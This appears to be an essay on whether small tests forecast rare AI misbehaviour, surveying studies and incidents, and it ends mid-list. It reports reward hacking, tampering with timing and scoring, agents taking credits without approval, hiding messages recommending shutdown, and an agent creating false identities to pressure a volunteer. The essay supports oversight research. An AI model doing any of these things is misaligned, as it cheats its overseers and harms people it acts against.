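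A test that only records whether each run failed therefore provides little information when no run fails. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more from the same test by measuring how close each request comes to causing a failure. A request's *elicitation probability* is the chance that one answer to it will show the behaviour. Researchers can estimate it by asking for many answers, or calculate the probability of a specific answer directly. A request with an elicitation probability of 1 percent can look safe to someone who tries it once.

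The method uses *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p).$$

If $S(\psi)$ is the fraction of requests with a score above $\psi$, then for the highest scores many distributions come close to a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives $-(\log n+b)/a$, the score that one request in $n$ should exceed. They then convert this score back into a probability.

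In a made-up test of 1,000 requests, 1 request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1 percent, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1 percent. A line through those two points gives the following forecast.

| One request in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | forecast |
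| 1 million | 26% | forecast |

A test in which no request failed more than about 1% of the time can imply that some requests in a large deployment will fail 25% of the time.

#### How well the extrapolation works

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on attempts to get instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86 percent of cases. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, the forecast was that close in 72 percent of cases. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones.

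The researchers also forecast choices that are closer to an agent's decisions. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, such as whether to avoid being shut down, under up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it has tools and a task.

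All these tests drew the small and large sets of requests from the same source, and the large set was at most a thousand times bigger. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method did badly on real chatbot requests marked as toxic in the dataset. For all eleven models they tried, it underestimated the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. In one example, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the larger set had only about eight times as many requests as the smaller one.

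Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a small test can miss an entire kind of request. If one request in 100 million is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of a million will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line used for the forecast then describes only the common kinds. A better formula cannot fix this if the model's reactions to common requests are unrelated to its reactions to the rare kind. They therefore train the model itself so that the forecast becomes accurate. In their two main experiments, a game about guarding a password and a small grid world with traps, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60.

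OpenAI's method relies less on extrapolation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) have a new model respond in a simulation of its future use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulation uses real, anonymised conversations and correctly predicted whether problems would become more or less common in 92 percent of cases. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the method works less well for very rare events, because a simulation of 10,000 conversations will usually contain no example of something that happens once in a million.

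### Someone has to name the behaviour first

Nearly all these forecasts start from a behaviour someone has already described. Jones and colleagues need a rule for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour. EleutherAI wrote a separate checker for each type of exploit, and warns that a model could find exploits that nobody is monitoring. SimHack sorts every attempt into correct, exploiting or other. If a model found a new exploit that also passed the full set of tests, SimHack would count it as a correct, honest solution competing with the known exploit.

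Beigi and colleagues' exploit count is more general because it includes any program that passes the weak tests and fails the complete ones. But developers who had a complete set of tests would normally train with it.

Two results from OpenAI suggest ways around the problem. According to The Decoder, the simulated deployments also uncovered previously hidden misbehaviour, presumably because the people or models reading the conversations were not looking for just one thing. Wang and colleagues also searched for internal changes without using their misalignment questions, and the toxic persona was still among the 100 features, out of 2.1 million, that had increased most. Someone who read through those 100 might have noticed it, but the researchers did not test whether they could have identified which features caused harm without the questions.

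An exploit that nobody has named could still leave early traces, but they would be scattered among attempts labelled "correct" or "other". A novelty score might pick them out, but it would probably have to compare the programs themselves, since most of the early exploits EleutherAI found came with reasoning that looked ordinary.

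## Whether conduct in small tasks foretells conduct in serious ones

Cawley reported a theory that minor cheating is a sign of worse to come. On that theory, a developer could count small exploits in inexpensive tests instead of looking for novelty. Unlike a novelty score, a count of exploits measures the same kind of conduct it is used to predict. However, it doesn't help predict welcome discoveries, and it covers only exploits that someone already knows how to recognise.

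The forecast will also fail if cheating depends more on the task than on the model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's o3 in 2025. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, o3 attempted reward hacking in about 1 percent of its attempts at METR's tasks. But when asked to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs (21 percent) by making the timing functions record almost no running time. With only 24 runs, the true rate for that task could be anywhere from about 9 to 40 percent, but even 9 percent is about nine times the average across tasks.

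An overall rate of reward hacking depends heavily on which tasks are included. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* concentrates on the most hackable task in RE-Bench, shortening the running time of a training script. This makes sense for studying an exploit, but the resulting rate would be a poor estimate for ordinary work.

Thaman compared small tasks, such as checking dates and counting the functions in a program, with larger ones. When agents had to complete five small tasks in a row, they used exploits 2.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 8.1 percent for chains of larger tasks. Longer chains led to more exploits in both cases, so a developer could learn of this trend from the small tasks but would underestimate the exploit rate on larger ones by a factor of three or four.

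Larger tasks are usually both harder and more important, and difficulty and importance may affect an agent's conduct differently. In a 2025 study by Palisade Research, models tampered with a chess game when they could not win. Nothing important depended on the game, so high stakes can't have been the reason.

### Obstacles and stakes

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, varied the obstacles and the stakes separately. They gave ten models seven computer tasks that an office might delegate, such as keeping a cloud service running on a short budget. Each task could be completed by an official procedure or by a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without the finance department's approval. They ran eight variants of each task three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs.

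Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The table shows how much each change to the tasks raised or lowered the rate.

| Change | Effect on the rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Blocking the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Making the policy on the shortcut vague | +4.8 |
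| Describing the task as critical | 0.0 |
| Adding existential framing to a critical task | −0.5 |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37. In the 83 cases where the record clearly showed an agent taking a shortcut to finish the task, the agent had tried the official route first in 74 and had opened the relevant policy in 69. In one budget task, GLM-5.1 scaled back the services, found itself 500 credits short, and took the credits from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the same kind of shortfall and left the task unfinished.

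These results are encouraging for small tests in one respect, because the described importance of a task made no difference. But a model may respond differently to a sentence about critical stakes than to an assignment with real consequences. Tests could also mislead a developer who used only tasks with a working official procedure. The rate would be about 2 percent, and the developer would learn little about what happens when the procedure fails. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) similarly concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the work, or to appear to complete it.

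Blocked agents can still behave well if they have another option. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, the shortcut rate in the blocked variant was 13 in 18. A reminder of the policy, a clear limit in the prompt, and an approved way to report the obstacle each cut the rate to 4 in 18. An explicit option to skip the task also reduced exploits in the coding tests described earlier. A forecast therefore has to account for what an organisation lets an agent do when it gets stuck, which is not a property of the model.

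### From one version to the next

Developers also want to predict how untested models will behave. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) used methods from criminology to study whether a model family's past behaviour predicts what its next version will do. They gave the same 20 small programming tasks to 44 model versions released between March 2025 and October 2026, drawn from six families.

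Each task came with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions. In one task, the agent had to write a function that recognises palindromes, but the fifth test passed only if the function rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". An honest agent would write a correct function, leave that test failing and tell the user about the contradiction. Agents cheated in 1,700 of 2,640 runs, or 64.4 percent, almost always by adding code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

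"Cheating" may be too strong a word for some of these runs. The instructions said that the task would be accepted only when all the tests passed, so an agent could have taken passing them as the actual instruction. Ozer and colleagues estimate that in about half of the cheating runs, the agent mentioned the faulty test in its final report. They define cheating by what the code does and make no claim about intent.

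Threats and criticism had little effect, as in Wiedermann-Möller's study. The rate was 64.7 percent with no pressure, 67.2 percent when the agent learned that its earlier attempts had failed, and 61.4 percent when it faced shutdown. Differences between versions explained 44 percent of the variation between runs, while the task and the pressure together explained 5 percent. But all 20 tasks set the same kind of trap, so these results are not evidence that the choice of task is unimportant in general.

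When the researchers had already observed a version, knowing its other runs reduced the prediction error by 42 percent. Predictions based on related versions were less accurate. The table covers the 38 versions that had a predecessor in the sample.

| Forecast of a version's cheating rate | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average of all versions | 27.9 |
| Average of its family | 24.4 |
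| Rate of the previous version | 18.3 |

The previous version gave the smallest error, averaging 18 points, but its advantage over the family average could be due to chance. Most versions were fairly close to their predecessors, but in 7 of the 38 cases the rate changed by at least 30 points.

| Earlier version | Cheating rate | Next version | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80% | Claude Opus 5 | 2% |
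| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | GPT-6 Sol | 57% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 57% | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | Gemini 4 Argon | 13% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 68% | Qwen3.8 Max | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 32% | DeepSeek R1 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |

Some of these pairs differ in size or design as well as age. For example, the two Gemini 2.5 models came out in the same month, and DeepSeek R1, unlike V3, is a reasoning model. The Kimi family varied least, with rates between 78 and 95 percent in all six versions.

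The three Claude versions after Opus 5 never cheated in 60 runs each. Each could still have a true cheating rate of up to about 5 percent, but the drop from Sonnet 5 is far too large to be luck. Inability to do the work doesn't explain the earlier cheating, since agents wrote otherwise correct code in about 99 percent of runs, whether or not they cheated.

Ozer and colleagues could not observe what the developers had changed. The rate may have fallen because developers trained against reward hacking, or because newer models recognise this kind of test and behave well as a result. In the second case, the falling rate would be evidence of how models behave when they know they are being tested, and small tests would have become less useful even though their results had improved.

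### One model in several tests

An agent cannot pass Ozer's test honestly. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) made the shortcut optional in *BAITBENCH*. They gave seven agents data-modelling tasks and told them to get the best possible score on a public test set. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but did not help on a second, hidden test set.

In the first task, many rows of data come from the same source, such as one user or device. The agent has to predict a number $y$ for each row, where

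$$y=\beta^{\top}x+b_e+\text{noise}.$$

Here $x$ is a list of 50 measurements, $\beta$ holds the weights that a model can legitimately learn, and $b_e$ is a fixed amount for source $e$, unrelated to the measurements. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can average a source's known results and use that average to predict that source's other rows. The hidden test set contains only new sources, so the agent has no known results to average.

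In the second task, the training data contains near-copies of the test rows, with the same answers. In the third, the labels are random, so an honest agent would report that nothing can beat 50 percent accuracy. Two AI judges compared the public and hidden scores, read each agent's work, and classed 57.1 percent of the submitted solutions as reward hacking.

The hacking rates were 82.5 percent for the first task, 72.5 percent for the second and 16.3 percent for the third, so the rate depended heavily on the kind of shortcut. The rate also fell from 70.7 percent with 100 rows of data to 47.9 percent with 100,000, perhaps because the real pattern is easier to find in a large dataset. The same agent sometimes took the shortcut and sometimes didn't on tasks with an identical structure, so a single clean run is weak evidence of good conduct.

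Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest exploit rate, 76.1 percent, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8 percent. But Kimi recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs, and its rate in the other runs was 46.8 percent. A model can therefore look honest by this measure just because it did little work.

The label is debatable, as in Ozer's test, because half the runs had no instruction about valid methods, and averaging a customer's past results is a normal technique if the same customers will come back. In the other half, the instructions explicitly warned against such shortcuts, and the rate was still 54.0 percent. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most with the warning, from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1 to 59.4 percent.

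Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports similar results from METR's 2025 work. The rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original prompt, 80 percent with "Please do not cheat", and 95 percent with a request to use only the methods the designer intended. All the figures are multiples of five, so METR may have made as few as 20 attempts with each prompt, and differences of this size could be due to chance.

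Several models were tested in more than one of these studies, so it is possible to check whether conduct in one small test predicts conduct in another.

| Model | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% (Thaman) | 77% (Ozer and colleagues) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues) | 76% (Prasad and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% (Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues) | 100% (Ozer and colleagues) |
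| Kimi K2.5 | 21% (Prasad and colleagues) | 78% (Ozer and colleagues) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% (Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues) | 90% (Ozer and colleagues) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% (Prasad and colleagues) | 73% (Ozer and colleagues) |

The rates were bound to differ between studies, because agents face different temptations in each test and different things are counted. Forecasting would only require the models to rank in the same order. Five models appear in both Ozer's and Prasad's studies, and the rank correlation between the models' rates in the two studies is −0.1. Five models are too few to rule out a real relation, but these results show no sign of one.

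Conduct in small and large tasks matches more closely when both offer the same kind of temptation. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward-hack in about 80 percent of its runs on an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code. Current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. That rate is close to the model's 76 percent on Prasad's much smaller tasks. Both tests gave the model a score to raise. The same model never took the shortcut in Wiedermann-Möller's office tasks, which gave it a job to finish and usually a written policy to follow.

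GPT-5.6 Sol also behaved similarly in small and larger coding tasks. It cheated in 97 percent of Ozer's runs, and it cheated more often on METR's suite of software tasks than any public model METR had tested on it. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates were 67 percent in Ozer's test and 63 percent in Gray Swan's. These matches fit Song and colleagues' finding that a model's habits are stable across similar tasks. But they are also the results that stand out when someone searches published work for agreement, and in each case the tests came too close together, or in the wrong order, to count as a forecast.

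General ability is not a reliable substitute for such tests. Rogero lists one study that found more reward hacking in more capable models except in GPT models, another that found the same except in Claude models, and a third, *SpecBench*, that found the opposite. A developer who knows only that a new model is more capable can't tell whether it will reward hack more or less often.

### Forecasting a response instead of a rate

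The way a model responds to changes in its situation may carry over from small tasks to serious ones better than its overall rate of misconduct. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied these responses in *Propensity Inference* at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They placed 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces where a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. They varied 12 features of each situation independently and collected 628,653 samples.

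Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a model pursuing goals of its own. These included a conflict between the model's goals and people's, and a threat to replace the model. The others, such as the date and the wording of general instructions, should not change a model's incentives. If $p$ is the chance of disapproved behaviour by model $M$ in environment $E$, and $F_1$ to $F_{12}$ are the features, the researchers fitted

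$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b_{M,E}+c_1(F_1)+\cdots+c_{12}(F_{12}).$$

Each $c_i$ is the amount by which a feature raises or lowers the log-odds. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, reports that a stated goal or a goal conflict multiplies the odds by roughly 1.5. That would raise a rate of 1 percent to about 1.5 percent, and a rate of 50 percent to 60 percent.

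Strategic and other features had about equal power to explain behaviour. When a stated goal or a goal conflict clearly affected a given model in a given environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92 percent of the time. This is useful for forecasting because it suggests that adding a goal conflict to a new situation will usually make behaviour worse. Other strategic features had much less consistent effects. For example, whether the disapproved action would achieve anything made little difference, although the researchers caution that the models may not have noticed this feature.

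The formula is of limited use for forecasting conduct in a new and serious setting, because the term $b_{M,E}$, which sets the starting level, differs for every pair of model and environment. The study can help forecast that a goal conflict would raise the odds in a new workplace by half, but not whether those odds start at one in a million or one in ten.

When the researchers added background material unrelated to the opportunity to misbehave, Anthropic's models misbehaved more, Meta's misbehaved less, and Google's hardly changed. If developers remove such material to make a test easier to run, they may therefore change which company's models look best.

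The researchers' first versions of the tests typically produced no misbehaviour, so they changed the environments until some appeared. This method can make a feature seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario that includes a threat of shutdown until a model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. The misbehaviour will probably decrease even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher stopped adjusting when the rate happened to be high. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing each change on randomly chosen combinations of features and models. They still doubt how well results from such environments carry over to ordinary use, and some of the models' outputs expressed suspicion of a test.

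One suggestion is that researchers study more ambiguous or lower-stakes behaviour, which occurs more often and so gives them enough cases to compare explanations, such as a misunderstood instruction and a wish to avoid shutdown. This is a good reason to use small tasks to find out why models misbehave, but how often they misbehave in those tasks may still be a poor guide to how often they misbehave elsewhere.

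Games can directly test whether a model's behaviour in a few cases predicts its behaviour in others. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in situations involving cooperation and competition. Using observations of a model in 5 to 10 scenarios, their method explained an average of 51 percent, and up to 70 percent, of the variation in its behaviour in other scenarios. At the average, the typical error was about 30 percent smaller than always predicting the mean would give.

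This is a genuine and fairly good forecast from a small sample, but the sampled scenarios and the predicted ones were all strategic games, so the method predicted more of the same kind of conduct. Za and colleagues also found that identical instructions to be "rational" shifted different model families in opposite directions, so a forecast calibrated on one family may be wrong for another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) criticises earlier work for testing only three to seven models, usually from one or two companies, because a difference between models may then come from one company's training choices. It offers 38 games that researchers can repeat with each new generation of models. They could then check whether forecasts like Za's hold for new versions, where the forecasts in Ozer's study were weakest.

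### Agents that leave things for one another

Most of these tests observe one agent at a time. Ozer's agents started every run with a fresh copy of the task and no memory of other runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues list the lack of cooperation between agents as a limitation. Agents in real use may share files, accounts and message channels, so one agent's exploit could become available to the rest.

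A test of single agents can be accurate and still poorly forecast what a group will do. In a made-up example, 100 agents each have a 1 percent chance of finding an exploit alone. Testing single agents would correctly measure that 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of the 100 finds the exploit is 63 percent. If an agent that finds it leaves the method where the others can see it, and half of them adopt it, exploits will make up about a third of all the agents' work on average, counting runs in which no agent finds it.

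Something similar to the first half of this example has happened. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity test in which some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could have reused. In 10 of the 122 runs, which involved seven models, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's intended scope. Testing each agent on its own would not have shown whether later agents would use what they found.

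### Serious cases read backwards

Another way to judge small signs is to start from a serious incident and look at what people had observed before it. One is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which were trying to cheat on a benchmark. Rogero's survey, published two months later, lists earlier cases from the same year:

- Qwen agents worked around a block on certain commands.
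- Claude Opus 4.6 found and decoded the answers to a web-research benchmark in two runs, and tried and failed in 16 others.
- In June, the software company Cursor estimated that 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on a coding benchmark came from finding a known answer.
- Days later, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had used exploits to reveal hidden tests.

No single system moved from small exploits to large ones, although the cases look like steps towards the breach when listed in this order. They involve models from three companies, and only the last case involved OpenAI's. Most of the agents did share an aim, which was to find the answers to a test. Someone who had read the earlier reports could reasonably have forecast that OpenAI's next models would look for answers too, but the reports would not have been enough to forecast that the models would attack another company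 to get them.

Several versions of ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, one of the year's true micro-novelties. In April, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had introduced to give the model a "nerdy" personality, which happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The company then used some of those answers to train later models, which strengthened the habit. Following up this odd turn of phrase in chat was therefore enough to find a flaw in the reward. The habit had no known connection with the breach three months later.

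In its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It expected larger and more robust ones to become substantially more plausible in the following months. The forecast did not name a company or a target. METR based its judgement of whether agents would attempt harm largely on reported incidents and on agents' cheating in its own demanding tasks. It gave little weight to benchmarks designed to measure a model's tendency to misbehave.

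UK AISI did not anticipate the severity of the behaviour in its own test, although its researchers had already completed the study of 23 models. Of the 19 actions outside the intended scope, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created false identities and tried to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a real software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm, but it reported signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours".

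Experts disagreed about how surprising this was. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute linked it to the long history of systems that find unexpected shortcuts, and said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. But some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, so neither the assignment nor the lack of an intended solution fully explains what they did. Mitchell was also speaking after the event, and hindsight may have made it look less surprising.

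Small coding tests would not have singled out Mythos 5. It was not among Ozer's 44 versions, and two related models had very different results. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, cheated in 80 percent of runs, while Claude Opus 5, released in July, cheated in 2 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97 percent but took far fewer of the out-of-scope actions than Mythos 5. The article does not give the number of runs for each model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

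Larger collections of cases have their own distortions, which come from how people gather incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, where it chose the most interesting examples from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. A count of incidents by company would therefore mostly reflect how much each company publishes. METR also acknowledges that it could have missed much more severe incidents.

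The catalogue still helps show how much an overseer could have noticed. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone, but it never effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25. The catalogue excludes welcome surprises, such as FunSearch's progress on the cap set problem, because they don't go against anyone's intentions, so it can't show whether the models that produce harmful surprises also produce valuable ones.

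Ozer's results suggest how many models might show the same early sign and then do nothing serious. Of the 28 versions in the study that were released before July 2026, 24 cheated in more than half of their runs. A developer who had run the same test before the breach and treated any rate above 50 percent as an alarm would have flagged nearly all of them.

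## What a warning would be worth and how to test it

An alarm that goes off for 24 of 28 models is little help in choosing between them. Even a much more selective alarm will usually be wrong if the event it warns of is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 deployments of AI agents will produce a harmful unanticipated strategy, a *base rate* of 1 percent. Suppose also that a high novelty score sets off an alarm in 70 percent of those deployments and 20 percent of the others.

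| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful strategy | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| No harmful strategy | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,050 | 7,950 | 10,000 |

Only 70 of the 2,050 alarms are correct, about 3.4 percent. The 70 percent and 20 percent rates are invented and may be too optimistic, since nobody has shown that a novelty score predicts harmful strategies.

### How often the alarm would be right

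The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often an alarm goes off for harmful cases than for harmless ones, here 70/20 = 3.5. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, applies it to the tools that US courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial. The relation is

$$\frac{\text{right alarms}}{\text{false alarms}}=\text{likelihood ratio}\times\frac{\text{base rate}}{1-\text{base rate}}.$$

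| Base rate | Alarms that are right, with a ratio of 3.5 | Ratio needed for half the alarms to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.35% | 999 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 99 |
| 10% | 28% | 9 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.3 |

Pollanen estimates that the court tools have ratios of about 2 to 6. Converting their scores into more accurate probabilities doesn't improve the ratio, because the same cases still rank highest. A stricter threshold can improve it, but the alarm then misses more harmful cases.

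Real detectors of agents' misbehaviour have the same difficulty. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that ranks a hijacked run as more suspicious than a harmless one about 88 percent of the time. When 2 percent of runs are hijacked, it raises 12 false alerts for every true one. It flags 12 percent of ordinary harmless runs but 39 percent of the harmless runs hardest to tell from attacks. For a novelty alarm, the hard cases would include welcome discoveries such as Move 37.

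The people who receive the alarms may also misread them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening, where a mammogram detects 80 percent of cancers and clears 90 percent of healthy women. If 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 percent of those who test positive have it, yet some physicians put that figure at 80 percent.

### When the alarm is still useful

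The alarm can help a team decide which deployments to inspect. If the team can inspect 2,050 deployments and always recognises a harmful strategy when it inspects one, it will find about 20 by choosing deployments at random and 70 by choosing flagged ones. Finding one harmful strategy takes about 29 inspections among flagged deployments, 100 among deployments chosen at random, and 265 among unflagged ones.

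The alarm changes the team's decision only if preventing one harmful strategy is worth between 29 and 265 inspections. If it is worth more, the team should inspect every deployment, flagged or not. If it is worth less, even the flagged deployments aren't worth inspecting.

A flag is a poor reason to cancel a deployment, because the developer would cancel 28 harmless ones for each harmful one. Unflagged deployments still call for caution, because they include 30 harmful strategies and their risk has fallen only from 1 percent to 0.38 percent.

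For single conversations the base rate can be far lower. Williams and colleagues found that in 35 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. At that rate, an alarm with a ratio of 3.5 would be right about once in every 800 times it went off.

Combining alarms helps if their errors are independent. Suppose a developer has four such alarms, each as good as the one above, and acts only when all four go off. The developer would be right to act 60 percent of the time, but would catch only 24 of the 100 harmful strategies. A developer can also use a weak alarm where harmful strategies are already common, for example on hard tasks with a weak grader. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector of AI-written essays. When 1 percent of essays are AI-written, 16 percent of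 the essays it flags are AI-written, and when half are, 95 percent of those it flags are.

### What the novelty score would have to add

A developer who already inspects hard tasks with weak graders has a warning system without any novelty score. The score has incremental validity only if it improves on what the developer already knows. Researchers could test this with a *regression*, a formula that predicts an outcome from several measurements at once:

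$$y_i=b_0+b_1\,\text{capability}_i+b_2\,\text{training}_i+b_3\,\text{exploit rate}_i+b_4\,\text{novelty}_i+e_i.$$

The outcome $y_i$ is the share of model $i$'s runs that contain a harmful unanticipated strategy. "Training" could be 1 for models that developers trained heavily by reinforcement learning and 0 for others, and the exploit rate comes from tests with known loopholes. The coefficient $b_4$ is the difference in the outcome between two models that differ by one unit of novelty and are otherwise alike, and $e_i$ is the part of the outcome that the formula does not predict.

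A novelty score can look useful by itself and still have a $b_4$ near zero. Suppose it has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and capability has a correlation of 0.7 with both. Once capability is in the formula, the correlation between novelty and the outcome falls to

$$\frac{0.5-0.7\times0.7}{1-0.7^2}\approx0.02.$$

The score would be worth using only if $b_4$ differed clearly from zero and adding novelty to the formula improved its predictions for models left out of the calculation. The improvement would also have to be large enough to change which models a developer inspects. A negative $b_4$ would be useful too, since it would mean that unusually conventional models need more attention.

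Even a clearly positive $b_4$ could mislead. If the capability measure is imprecise, the novelty score may add information simply because it is another rough measure of capability. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) gives a sense of how much a second measure can add, using a leaderboard of AI models. An average of the other benchmarks explained 77 percent of the variation in scores on tests of economically useful work, and a more detailed summary of the same benchmarks explained 81 percent. With a different family of prediction methods, the detailed summary did worse than the average. Zhu also found that general capability closely follows release date, so the regression should include the date.

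*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) shows that a measurement from chats can help predict which models will make the same mistakes. The researchers collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how well the answers of two models compress together, which is a sign of shared patterns, and corrected for length and character frequency. Pairs with less in common were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, even after the researchers controlled for capability and similarity of meaning. The correlation between difference and shared errors was modest, averaging −0.22, but it was negative on every benchmark. The study compares pairs of models on exam-like questions and leaves agents with tools to future work.

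### How many models a test needs

A correlation of that size is easy to miss. To detect a true correlation $r$ with 80 percent probability, at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2+3$$

independent models. (The function artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, is close to $r$ itself when $r$ is small.) That is about 29 models for a correlation of 0.5, 85 for 0.3 and 194 for 0.2.

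| Models | Smallest correlation that counts as significant | Rough chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 | 10% |
| 17 | 0.48 | 20% |
| 44 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 83 | 0.22 | 80% |

The study that looked for new ideas in agents' research covered seven models, while AGC-Bench tested 83. A study of seven models would probably miss a true correlation of 0.3, because in a sample that small a correlation must reach about 0.75 to be significant. If it did find a significant one, the estimate would therefore be at least two and a half times too large.

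These figures assume that the models are independent, but versions from one company share data, methods and sometimes each other's outputs. If each family has $m$ models, and the correlation between members of the same family is $r_x$ for the novelty score and $r_y$ for the outcome, then $n$ models are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}}\approx\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r_x r_y}$$

independent ones. With five models per family and both correlations at 0.7, 85 models are worth about 29. Researchers would need about 250 models from 50 families to make up the difference, and there may not be 50 families of capable agents.

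Linguists have the same problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) handles it with a *hierarchical model*, which splits each language's value into a part shared by its family and a part of its own. In one example, this showed a correlation across families but could not establish whether it held within them. That would matter to a developer comparing two of its own models, since a pattern across companies might not hold within one company. Grouping models by company may also be too crude. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs family trees of language models from their outputs and uses the distances between models to predict benchmark results.

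Noise in the measurements further raises the number of models needed. If repeated measurements of the novelty score have a correlation of only 0.7 with each other, and so do repeated measurements of the outcome, a true correlation of 0.3 will look like 0.21, and detecting it takes about 176 models instead of 85. Repeating the tests reduces the noise, but the study would still need at least 85 models, and each might need many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a difference of two percentage points between agents' success rates takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a difference of one point takes 36.

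### A test, step by step

No known study has carried out a test like the following, although each part has a precedent.

1. Before testing any model, the researchers publish the prompts, the games, the reference set of earlier answers and the formula for the novelty score. They also publish the regression and state how large $b_4$ must be to count as success.
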